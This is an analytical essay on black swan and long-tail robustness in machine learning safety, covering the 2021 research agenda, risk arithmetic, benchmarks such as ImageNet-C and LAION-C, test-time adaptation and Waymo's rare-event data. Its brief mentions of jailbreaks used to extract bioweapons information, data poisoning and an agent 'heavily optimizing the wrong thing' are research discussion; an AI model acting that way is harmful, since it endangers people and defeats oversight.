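# Black swan and long-tail robustness as a machine learning safety problem

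## What the 2021 paper meant by black swans and long tails

Machine learning (ML) systems learn their behaviour from data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Robustness is an ML system's ability to keep working under conditions that its data did not prepare it for. For example, a driving system may encounter a road sign in an unusual place, or a trading system may face a market that is falling faster than any in its records. Researchers often call the worst surprises of this kind black swans, and use "the long tail" to refer to the great variety of odd cases that are each rare.

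In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda that covers black swans and long tails under one heading, "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness". The agenda has four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, and monitoring means noticing them, for instance by detecting anomalies or finding hidden functions in a model. Alignment means giving systems objectives that represent human values and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. The fourth area, called external safety in early versions of the paper and systemic safety in later ones, concerns the setting in which people use ML. It covers defending the surrounding software against cyberattack and improving the decisions of the institutions in charge. Hendrycks and his colleagues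 treat rare events as a safety problem rather than ordinary engineering, mainly because they doubt that commercial incentives are enough to make companies prepare for them.

Robustness has two parts. One deals with extreme or unusual events that nobody planned. The other, adversarial robustness, deals with people who design inputs to make a system fail, such as a malware author who alters a program until the detector misses it. Failures have to be counted differently in the two cases, because an attacker who finds a weakness can exploit it every time, however rarely it would come up by chance, while the risk from accidents depends partly on how often they happen naturally. A table in the paper's appendix matches research problems to the hazards they help with, and black swan research has no mark in the column for adversaries and deception.

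### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and colleagues explain what robustness contributes with a small piece of risk arithmetic. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, and the risk from it is a product:

*risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × the harm it does*

The 2021 paper uses a wet floor as its example. A fan that dries the floor makes the hazard less prevalent, which corresponds to systemic safety. A warning sign reduces exposure if people heed it, which corresponds to monitoring. An elderly person is more easily hurt by a fall than a young adult, and robustness research tries to reduce this kind of susceptibility, called vulnerability. Alignment has no counterpart in the example because the danger lies in the floor and not in the person crossing it, whereas an ML system can itself be the danger. The paper describes alignment as making systems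 inherently less hazardous.

Reducing vulnerability, the last factor, is especially useful against black swans because it helps even when there is no warning. Someone can put up a warning sign only after a person or a detector has noticed the water.

### Five terms that are easy to confuse

The term "black swan" comes from the writer Nassim Taleb. In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he gives such an event three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly pointed to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. The third concerns human hindsight and matters little in ML, where a black swan has to be both surprising and extreme in its impact.

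Later writers on AI safety have not always required a black swan to be surprising. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines one as "a rare but catastrophic failure". One of its examples is a user who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, and uses it to obtain information about bioweapons. Under the 2021 paper's division, that is an attack and belongs to the adversarial half. *Position* (2025) also uses the term for catastrophic failures in complex AI systems, though its formal definition keeps the idea of severe states that nobody has accounted for. The looser usage can mislead, because evidence that a method makes a familiar kind of catastrophe rarer doesn't show that it helps with surprises.

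The 2021 paper uses "long tail" in two senses without distinguishing them. When Hendrycks and colleagues call stop signs long-tailed, they mean that stop signs take a great many forms, most of them rare. Suppose a road network produces a thousand kinds of oddity and each occurs once in a million miles. A car will then meet an oddity about every thousand miles, although it may never meet the same kind twice. This is one way to read a remark by the political scientist Scott Sagan that the paper prints in the margin: "Things that have never happened before happen all the time." The appendix defines long-tail hazards as unusual or extreme events from a long-tailed distribution, which makes the size of events part of the meaning as well as their variety.

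Size is better discussed as tail risk, the expected harm from rare, extreme outcomes. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a companion page to the textbook AI Safety Book, contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark usually can't attack many people at once, so the deadliest attacks account for a small share of all the people hurt. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few huge fires may account for most of the forest lost, and a guess about the size of the next fire can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Similarly, if a system loses $100 once in a hundred uses and $10 million once in a million uses, the common fault costs an average of $1 per use and the rare one $10. But a test of a few thousand uses will most likely show only the common fault.

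That sum needs a probability for the rare loss. An unknown unknown has none, because it is a hazard that nobody has identified. A known unknown is a hazard that people have identified but understand imperfectly. John Kay, in *Radical uncertainty* (2016), sees "a world of difference" between improbable draws from a known distribution and extreme events that nobody had imagined, and holds that crises usually come from the latter. According to the 2021 paper, something novel is an unknown unknown when it emerges and can become a known unknown once somebody detects it.

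Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Much of it is foreseeable. For example, developers who train a camera system on summer roads know that winter is coming. A black swan also need not involve any shift, and Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) try to make this precise in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*. They object to a standard view that black swans originate in an unpredictable, changing environment. They use a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and actions with a reward for each step and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. The decision-maker works from a copy of this process in which one function distorts the rewards and another distorts the probabilities, in line with findings that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and misjudge the odds of rare events. A black swan is a combination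 of state and action that occurs with a small probability, but that the decision-maker believes impossible and whose reward the decision-maker overrates.

Lee and colleagues prove that this distortion does not change which policy is best if the decision has a single step or there are only two states. With as few as three states and two steps, it can. They conclude that the gap between the best policies in the distorted and real worlds widens as the environment grows more complex or the decisions take more steps. Someone who misjudges an environment can therefore be surprised by it even if it never changes.

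Their real-world example is weaker. They argue that only investors' perception of Lehman Brothers changed in the 72 hours before its bankruptcy, but a bank's circumstances change when investors lose confidence in it. Their classification also depends on the time window, since any black swan counts as arising in a fixed environment if the interval is short enough.

### Stop signs, the Flash Crash and 1987

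The paper's everyday example is the stop sign. A driving system has to recognise signs that are tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED panel. It also has to disregard some signs that it recognises, such as one printed on a shirt, one on an open gate, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Better image recognition does not help with these, because the system has to judge from the sign's surroundings whether it applies. The example illustrates a long tail clearly, but it is a poor example of a black swan because the variants can be listed in advance and a misread sign, though it can kill, does not have the scale of a market collapse. The problem can also occur without distribution shift, since the training data may contain upside-down signs as often as the road does and still contain too few to learn from.

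The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 had the scale of a black swan. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell almost 1,000 points, and the market lost $1 trillion in value for a few minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Flash Crash One Year Later*. US regulators traced the trigger to a trader who wanted to hedge a position by selling 75,000 e-mini contracts, a type of stock-index future. The trader left the sale to an algorithm that sent out orders at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Such a rule can create a feedback loop, because if buyers quickly resell, volume rises and the algorithm sells faster into a falling market.

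Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the episode that computer systems can both create long-tail events and succumb to them. That is fair, and unlike the stop sign example, the crash involved systems that altered the market they were trading in. However, Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention that prices had recovered most of their losses by 3:07 p.m. The selling rule was also a fixed formula, so the crash is evidence about automation in general and applies to systems that learn only by analogy.

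The 2021 paper describes the stock market crash of 1987 as a long-tail event that was a known unknown to a prescient few and an unknown unknown to almost everybody else. Whether something is a black swan therefore depends on whose expectations are considered. This is awkward for ML because the developers' expectations can differ from what the training data contains. No experienced driver would be astonished by an officer with an upside-down sign, but a model may have no example of one in its training data.

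### The research they proposed

Much of the work the paper proposes is harsher testing. It calls for benchmarks and environments that stress systems until they fail, using new and extreme distribution shifts, including some that are hard even for humans. These should preferably be "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, rather than "mild" ones. Because real examples of rare events are scarce, the paper also allows simulated data, provided it captures the structure of real long-tail events.

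The paper also calls for interactive environments, because a fixed set of test images cannot show what happens after a mistake. In these environments, a random shock could irreversibly change the course of events, or a system's outputs could alter its surroundings and return to it as inputs, as in the Flash Crash. Such environments would also reveal competent errors, in which an agent skilfully carries out the wrong routine. Object-recognition accuracy does not measure these errors. The paper's example is a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but books it to the wrong destination.

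Because data and parameter count largely determine how well many ML systems perform, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* suggests that researchers could look for highly unusual but helpful sources of training data. They could also use augmentation, which makes new training examples by altering existing ones, to produce inputs that would be difficult or impossible to collect in nature. But whoever designs a simulated surprise has already imagined it. Such training prepares systems for unknown unknowns only if practice with one kind of strangeness carries over to another, which researchers would need to test by experiment.

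Finally, the 2021 paper calls for models that adapt quickly to novel experience after deployment, because training cannot anticipate everything. Attackers could exploit this by planting data for a model to learn from, so the paper pairs adaptation with defences against poisoned data, meaning data corrupted to change a model's behaviour.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggests that it may be possible to unify robustness to black swans with robustness to adversaries. A system built to withstand the worst environment an adversary can devise might also withstand the worst that arises by chance. If a system keeps its error below some bound for every input in a given set, it does so for an input drawn at random from that set, but the bound need not hold for inputs outside the set. Much adversarial research in 2021 let the attacker make only small changes to an image, and no small change to an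 ordinary street scene puts a stop sign on a pedestrian's shirt. The paper urges broader definitions of attack. It also suggests that robustness to black swans could help against future adversaries, who could create novel events or strike during a crisis.

### How the authors rated the problem

The appendix grades the agenda's twelve research problems from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Black swan and tail-risk robustness gets two dots for each.

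| Factor | One dot | Two dots | Three dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Progress reduces the risk of catastrophes | Progress directly reduces risk from potential permanent catastrophes | Progress directly reduces risk from more plausible permanent catastrophes |
| Neglectedness | Among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | Some attention at leading ML conferences, or neighbouring problems are hardly neglected | Few related papers appear consistently at leading ML conferences |
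| Tractability | Large efforts would probably not pay off yet | Researchers can expect steady progress | A large effort would pay off well, and easy gains are available |

Black swan robustness gets two dots for importance, the lowest grade that any problem in the appendix receives on that measure, while five of the twelve problems get three. Anomaly detection, which belongs to monitoring, scores higher than black swan robustness on importance and tractability and the same on neglectedness. Adversarial robustness has the same grades as black swan robustness except for neglectedness, where it gets one dot, although the authors consider robustness to unforeseen attackers fairly neglected. They offer the grades as a rough snapshot of the value of additional work, and they warn that neglected problems would suddenly become overcrowded if the entire community acted on the grades in the same way.

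## The argument that rare events need their own safety research

Hendrycks and colleagues make their case for studying black swans in a few short paragraphs of the 2021 paper. It rests on four premises:

1. ML systems in high-stakes settings will meet events outside their training.
2. Those events account for much of the total harm.
3. More data and larger models do not remove the weakness.
4. Developers have little incentive to prepare for something that has never happened.

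If all four claims hold, neither ordinary technical progress nor the market will solve the problem, so someone has to work on it deliberately. The argument also depends on the assumptions that such work can succeed and that it differs from existing research. Critics have mostly attacked those two assumptions and the claim about scale.

### How strong the premises are

A machine learning system used on open roads or in financial markets will meet events that its training data did not contain. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such events to become more extreme, because future systems will work in larger and more connected environments with more feedback loops. They also argue that matching human performance would not be enough, because even groups of people cope badly with such events, as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed.

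As with the $100 and $10 million faults described earlier, rare failures can account for most of the harm, and finding them can take a great deal of testing. Suppose an ordinary failure happens once in 1,000 uses and costs 1 unit, while a rare failure happens once in a million uses and costs 10,000 units. The expected loss per use is then:

*ordinary failures: 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001*

*rare failures: 1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 0.01*

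Suppose a system has an ordinary failure about once in 1,000 cases and a rare failure, which does 10,000 times as much harm, about once in a million. The rare failures make up about 91 per cent of the expected loss, so eliminating every ordinary failure would reduce it by only 9 per cent. Yet a test of 10,000 cases would show about ten ordinary failures and would miss the rare kind about 99 per cent of the time. A developer would need to test about three million cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a rare failure at least once.

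However, because the rare failure is a thousand times less frequent, it dominates the total loss only if each occurrence causes more than a thousand times as much loss. If it caused 100 units of loss, it would make up about 9 per cent of the total, and the developer would be right to start with the ordinary faults. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of extreme losses but do not estimate this ratio for any ML system. Their premise is plausible for markets and power grids, where one failure can set off others, but less so for a system whose mistakes stay local.

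The evidence that scale is not enough comes from driving. In 2021, models trained on Internet data and on petabytes of driving data still could not handle unusual road scenarios reliably. This shows that the data of the time was insufficient, but it does not rule out that a realistic amount of additional data would be enough. Later evidence could overturn the premise about scale more easily than the other three.

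Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies have reasons to make their systems partly robust. The incentive is weaker for events outside anyone's experience, because preparation costs money now and nobody can point to a past loss it would have prevented. Regulation does not fill this gap if, as they argue, strict rules almost always follow a catastrophe, since such rules make a repeat less likely but come too late for the first case. Their main example of competitive pressure is the 737 MAX, which Boeing built with unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The case illustrates cutting corners on safety but is weak evidence about black swans, because more careful inspection might well have caught the faults.

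They also argue for starting early, citing a report for the US Department of Defense which found that developers make about 75 per cent of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. Research that begins after a disaster may therefore come too late to change the design easily.

### From unreliable systems to catastrophe

The premises so far concern accidents of any size. The 2021 paper only hints at existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, to avoid putting off ML researchers who dismiss the idea. Hendrycks made the connection openly in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, where he argued that safety requires high reliability and that AI systems may surpass people in important respects before they become reliable. At the time, nobody had a classifier that was reliable on atypical inputs even for MNIST,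 a simple collection of handwritten digits on which classifiers do very well.

The danger comes from agents that optimise, meaning they search for the actions that best achieve a goal. Hendrycks wrote that if a novel or extreme event makes such an agent unreliable, the agent could start "heavily optimizing the wrong thing". A sufficiently powerful agent that did this could pose an existential risk.

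This step requires more than brittleness, because the agent that Hendrycks worries about stays skilled in a new situation but no longer pursues its intended goal, as in the 2021 paper's competent errors. A digit classifier given an odd input just gives a wrong answer. If novelty usually damages an agent's skill as well, most failures will be clumsy and easier to contain. The MNIST example therefore supports the claim that reliability is hard to achieve, but not that unreliable agents will pursue wrong goals effectively.

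### Who took the argument up

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, released an online course called Introduction to ML Safety. One lecture covers black swans as a type of hazard, and another covers ways to make models robust to them.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) then funded research through a call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It planned to spend $20 million over two years, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Much like the 2021 paper, the call argues that a fixed test set gives only limited assurance about unprecedented conditions, and that safety requires resilience to unknown unknowns. NSF listed resilience to tail risks among the kinds of safety it would support and excluded research on securing systems against adversaries.

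NSF announced the first awards, totaling $10.9 million for 11 projects. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to stress-test learning systems in power grids under rare or unexpected events. A team at the University of Virginia planned to find rare but realistic scenarios in which driving software fails, and then improve the software. Several other awards went to broader work on safety guarantees, so only part of the total went to research on rare events.

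Hendrycks also co-wrote *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), which covers much of the same ground as the 2021 paper from the standpoint of existential risk. Its robustness section defines robustness to include unforeseen, highly impactful events but lists only one problem, adversarial robustness. Unknown unknowns and unexpected rare events appear under anomaly detection, where the task is to notice the event so that a person can review it or the system can switch to a cautious policy. The list leaves out the 2021 paper's separate problem of withstanding a black swan once it has arrived. A warning helps only if there is time to act on it, and the Flash Crash unfolded within minutes.

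### Whether this is just capability research

If more capable models handle rare events better anyway, safety researchers do not need to study those events separately. NSF guarded against this by excluding proposals that would increase safety mainly as a "downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues examined how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They ranked models by capability and by safety score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They measured capability with a combined score on a dozen standard benchmarks for language models, and with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for image models. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings agree perfectly, and a negative one means that more capable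 models tend to do worse on safety. They treated a correlation below 40 per cent as low.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that image classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions about what a text implies, chosen to fool language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Standard language questions with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
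| PGD on ImageNet | Photographs with small changes calculated to cause errors | −41.8% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |

ImageNet-A comes closest to the long tail because its photographs are unaltered. The course's lecture on black swan robustness uses it along with ANLI. Models rank in almost the same order on ImageNet-A as they do on ordinary accuracy. This result is in tension with the 2022 problem list, in which Hendrycks and the other contributors wrote that higher accuracy on familiar kinds of data does not necessarily provide high robustness.

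Still, a correlation between rankings does not show how well the best model performs. Every model could fail on half of the unusual photographs without changing the ranking. ImageNet-A also measures performance on odd inputs rather than extreme ones, because an error on any photograph counts the same. The finding is therefore strong evidence against using these benchmarks to demonstrate safety progress, but much weaker evidence that capable models will withstand a market collapse.

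Ren and colleagues still suggest, contrary to the 2021 argument, that researchers may do more good by working on problems that will persist as models grow than on safety properties that improve with capability. To justify separate work on black swans, supporters would need a measure of robustness that does not simply reward general capability.

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate, shows that a safety measure can be largely independent of accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, has a 98.5 per cent correlation with accuracy on ImageNet because it mixes calibration with accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error excludes accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy is only 15.2 per cent.

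Something similar might work for rare events, such as comparing models that have equal accuracy on ordinary cases. Ren and colleagues report that early work on corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but that later researchers moved away from them. They doubt that researchers will keep holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular, and they would rather build the control into the measure itself.

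### Preparing for what nobody can foresee

People can sometimes prepare for unknown unknowns by limiting damage without predicting its cause. For example, a cap on how much a trading program may sell in a minute limits the loss from runaway selling, whatever sets it off. However, someone still has to know in advance that selling needs a cap.

Ming Jin and Hyunin Lee offer a more ambitious reply in *Position*, which they wrote with support from the NSF programme. They want AI safety to become antifragile, Taleb's word for things that get better when shocks hit them. They take over the framework of Lee and colleagues, in which the agent works from a distorted copy of the real decision process with the same states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Jin and Lee define a robustness gap:

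*gap = real value of the best policy − real value of the policy that looks best in the agent's model*

They say a black swan occurs when this gap is large, and they conclude that black swans are inevitable in complex systems. Their theorem supports only a weaker claim, that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, "one can construct" a distorted model that leads the agent to a catastrophically bad policy. It does not show whether real agents have such models.

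Jin and Lee also prove a minimum size for the gap when the agent values the truly best policy almost correctly, badly misvalues the policy it chooses, and sees the chosen policy as only slightly better than the best one. Suppose the best policy is worth 100 and the agent values it at 101. The agent instead chooses a policy that it values at 103 but has overestimated by 10. That policy is really worth 93, so the gap between it and the best policy is 7. In the general formula, the minimum gap is likewise the large error (10) minus the small error (1) and the apparent advantage (2).

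The mathematics is sound, but the proof assumes the large error. Jin and Lee justify this assumption by citing a result in which the guaranteed error shrinks as the rare state becomes less likely. For the rarest events, the guaranteed error may be too small to outweigh the other two terms, in which case the proof does not guarantee a gap.

The assumption that the agent's model contains every real state matters even more for unforeseeable events. Lee and colleagues admit that it may seem unrealistic. They address this by adding any state the agent has failed to notice to its model, with a probability of zero. An outside observer who knows about the state can do this, but the agent cannot. The framework therefore better describes an agent that knows of a possibility and considers it impossible than one that has never thought of it.

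Jin and Lee's remedy has two loops. In the fast loop, developers look for the best policy under their current model of the world. In the slow loop, they revise that model whenever an attack, an accident or other evidence contradicts it. Jin and Lee average the gap over successive revisions and call a system antifragile if the average falls over time and fragile if it rises. They recommend stress tests in sandboxes (closed environments where failures do no outside harm), monitoring after deployment, and a shared register of known weaknesses. They also suggest using records of near misses to train for rare events.

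This approach partly avoids the objection, because nobody has to predict a particular disaster if lessons from smaller surprises carry over to it. But it helps little when no smaller surprise comes first. In the example of ordinary and rare failures, a developer who tested 10,000 cases would almost always learn only about the ordinary ones.

Progress is also hard to measure, because calculating the gap requires a complete model of the real world, which nobody has. Jin and Lee allow developers to use the best model the community can build instead. But that model will omit any event nobody has imagined, so the measured gap can shrink while the danger from that event stays the same. Jin and Lee accept that perfect avoidance is unrealistic and describe designing antifragile methods as an open problem.

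### Overlap with adversarial robustness

Many of the surprises that Jin and Lee cite from ML are new kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks and hidden backdoors, so they overlap with adversarial robustness. An engineer from the oil and gas industry who took part in the 2022 course found a similar overlap in its lectures. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the engineer reported seeing no difference between the material on adversarial robustness and that on black swans. Both seemed to be mainly about adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that make it fail. The engineer also found no particularly extreme stressors in the black swan material and could not see why its examples of failure were more severe than others.

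Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, commented on the review but did not answer this complaint. His closest remark was about the course's reliance on image classifiers. The reviewer doubted that techniques such as rotating images would help align far more powerful AI. Woodside agreed, but wrote that such techniques can give insight into what general robustness requires. The reviewer also suggested that making classifiers robust to attack was much the same as making them more capable. Woodside replied that the two are anticorrelated, because robust models tend to be less accurate.

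That reply works for adversarial robustness, but supporters of black swan research cannot easily use it. Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation for calculated changes to images, which is consistent with Woodside's view, but the result for ImageNet-A is the opposite. The contrast suggests that the two kinds of test measure different things. It also makes robustness to unusual natural images look more like ordinary capability research, so using these figures to answer one objection strengthens the other.

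The figures are also not fully comparable. Ren and colleagues used standard models for ImageNet-A and adversarially trained models for the calculated changes. Many of the adversarially trained models were versions of the same network trained against attacks of different strengths. If stronger adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, as Woodside's remark implies, that effect alone could produce a negative correlation.

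Hendrycks described black swan robustness in the Alignment Newsletter as "a simpler problem on the way to adversarial robustness", which suggests that the two problems differ more in difficulty than in kind. NSF separated them more firmly by excluding work on adversaries, but it funded a University of Virginia project whose title includes the words "Adversarial scenarios". These choices are consistent because researchers can find rare accidents much faster with a program that actively searches for failures than by waiting for them to happen, even if nobody on the road intends any harm. Researchers can therefore share methods across the two problems, though they still have to count failures differently.

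## Unfamiliar inputs: how robustness is tested and improved

Researchers have tested the 2021 premise about scale, that more data and larger models leave the weakness in place, mostly with one kind of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. If X is the input and Y the right answer:

*P(X) changes, while P(Y | X) stays the same*

Under covariate shift, a model's inputs change but the correct responses to them don't. When a self-driving car trained mostly in sunshine drives into fog, a stop sign looks different but still means stop. If a state bans right turns at red lights, the correct action at the same junction changes even though the junction looks the same, which is called concept drift. A model can in principle handle covariate shift using what it has already learned, but it cannot infer a new law from how a junction looks.

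The same change in the world can be a covariate shift for one system and a change in the right answer for another, depending on what inputs they receive. Suppose a road crew closes a lane with cones. A car that detects the cones faces a covariate shift, because cones across a lane already meant "keep out". If a car relies only on a stored map, its input is the same as yesterday but the right answer has changed.

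### Why ImageNet-C stopped working

In 2019, Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of covariate shift. They took the photographs that researchers use to check models trained on ImageNet and altered them in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The alterations included noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. The models were trained on clean photographs, so a model that still recognised a blurred dog was handling a kind of input it had not been trained on.

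That changed when developers began to train on huge, largely unfiltered collections of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, one such collection, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar images. A high score on ImageNet-C may now mean that a model generalises well, or only that it saw similar corruptions in training. Recent models also score so close together that the test barely separates them.

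### LAION-C

Li and colleagues built a replacement from six synthetic distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. They grouped 285 ImageNet categories into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and chose 273 photographs for each class. Applying each distortion at five intensities produced about 131,000 images. They set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing, which is about 6 per cent accuracy with 16 classes.

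The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that its images are further from web data than ImageNet-C is. First, a search of LAION shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions are common there, though it doesn't show that LAION-C's are absent. Second, models with similar scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C have widely differing scores on LAION-C. This is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because the team chose distortions partly for being hard. The best evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by the average and spread of the features that a neural network extracts from them. On this measure, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C is about 40. But the distance describes whole collections, so it doesn't rule out similar images on the web, which certainly contains some photomosaics and glitch art.

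The team tested 58 vision models, and tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. For comparison, 19 students did the task in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Students with high accuracy earned a cash bonus. Each student classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials. They practised on other distortions first, so that they would not get used to the ones in the test.

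The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. The last two columns show this for ViT-H, a large model trained on LAION, before and after further training on the six distortions.

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Best person | Best model | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other photographs of similar colour replace each tile | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
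| Vertical lines | Short coloured strokes replace the picture | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Segments and colour channels slide sideways | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become alternately brighter and darker | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Up to 1,000 shapes cover the picture | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Up to 1,200 small image patches cover the picture | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

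The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and do far better on the other three. The strongest single model averaged 67.5 per cent over all six, compared with 55.2 per cent for the best people and 47.0 per cent for the average person.

The human data in this comparison are limited, however. Each student appears to have seen only two of the distortions, so the best human score on each distortion came from a group of about six people, who saw each image only briefly. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92 per cent of the object. Li and colleagues think that models still get some of these images right by using the visible background, which works for a boat on water but could fail for a boat on a trailer.

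People and models also make mistakes on different images. To measure this, the team compared how often a person and a model were both right or both wrong with how often they would be by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If two observers are each right 60 per cent of the time, they would agree by chance on 52 per cent of images (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If they agree on 66 per cent, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.3. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and the models' values stayed below about 0.45. This matters for safety because a human supervisor cannot easily guess which inputs the model will get wrong.

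The premise that scale is not enough is now much weaker for distorted pictures. Only a few years earlier, people were far ahead of every model on tests like LAION-C. Older networks trained only on ImageNet still average between 19 and 33 per cent on LAION-C, while the largest models, trained on far more data, reach 55 to 67 per cent. Scale does not explain everything, though. Two mid-sized models score 85.4 and 85.5 per cent on ordinary photographs, but 36.4 and 47.1 per cent on LAION-C. The model with the lower LAION-C score had learned from LAION's web images. The cause is unclear because the two also differ in design, but a capability ranking would hide this difference in robustness.

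Even a perfect score on LAION-C would be poor evidence of robustness to black swans. Its designers foresaw every distortion, and the right answer is always one of 16 familiar classes. Every error also counts equally, as it does on ImageNet-A. Developers can train on any distortion once they know about it. Li and colleagues ask them not to train on LAION-C, because its distortions would then no longer be unfamiliar to models, as happened with ImageNet-C.

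### Training on altered images

AugMix, an augmentation method that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, puts each training image through several short chains of random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its colours. It blends the results with one another and then with the original. Training also penalises the model for giving different predictions for the original and altered versions. PixMix, a successor from 2022, mixes in fractals and other intricate pictures to expose the model to more complex structure.

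AugMix excludes operations that duplicate ImageNet-C corruptions, so that the benchmark tests whether training on some image changes makes a model robust to others. But Eric Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 that augmentations improved performance on ImageNet-C largely when they resembled its corruptions, which Li and colleagues cite as a warning.

The last two columns of the table show the effect of training a model on the same distortions used to test it. The team trained ViT-H on more than 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions, and its average accuracy on distorted images rose from 57 to 88 per cent. Its accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent. The team did this to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, and does not recommend it as a way to achieve robustness. Because training and testing used the same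 six distortions, the gain shows that developers can fix a known weakness. To learn about unforeseen weaknesses, researchers would have to train on five distortions and test on the sixth.

### Adapting after deployment

The 2021 paper also wanted models that adjust to novelty in use. An early method was Tent, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues published that year. Tent needs no labels. It measures how undecided a model is about a batch of new inputs, using the entropy of its predictions:

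*H = −Σ p log p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to each class. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33. Tent lowers the entropy by adjusting only a small set of parameters, which rescale and shift the signals inside the network. If a camera's images have all become darker, this can bring the internal signals back into the range that the later layers were trained on.

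Tent rewards confident predictions whether or not they are correct. This helps if most of the model's initial predictions are right, but if the model has misclassified the scene, Tent can make it more confident in the wrong answer. Tent also works best on a steady stream of similar inputs, so it suits a week of fog better than a single unusual event.

A model can also use more computation for each decision without changing its parameters. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tried this on rare driving scenes by having a model sample several possible routes, and its score rose from 7.30 to 7.39 on a ten-point scale. The gain was small, and unlike adaptation, the extra computation does not make the model better prepared for the next scene.

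### Collecting and simulating rare road events

Xu and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, built their dataset by using automatic rules and a language model to search driving logs for 11 categories of difficult scene. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of logs, the search picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of what it found, or roughly 0.03 per cent of all the driving. The published dataset contains 4,021 such scenes.

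Human raters score three possible routes through a scene from 0 to 10, and a model scores well if its own route stays close to a highly rated one. Training on the rare scenes raised one model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22. Among the outside entries whose methods Xu and colleagues describe, the best scored 7.99.

The scoring is a poor guide to tail risk because no route can get less than 4. A model that drove perfectly in 99 scenes and hit a work crew in the hundredth would average 9.94. The test also compares a planned route with a recording, so the model's choice never affects what happens next, as it would in the interactive environments the 2021 paper called for.

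Simulation can supply both the consequences and events that are too rare to record. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things that no Waymo car has encountered. After further training, the Waymo version also produces matching data for lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or send the car along a different route to see what would have happened. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

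These demonstrations are impressive, but Waymo doesn't report how much safer they make its cars. Three months later, it recalled vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A fast road is a different setting from a cul-de-sac, so the recall doesn't show that training in simulation fails. But it shows that engineers can think of floods, and even simulate one, without covering the situation that the car handles badly.

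### The freeway closures of 2026

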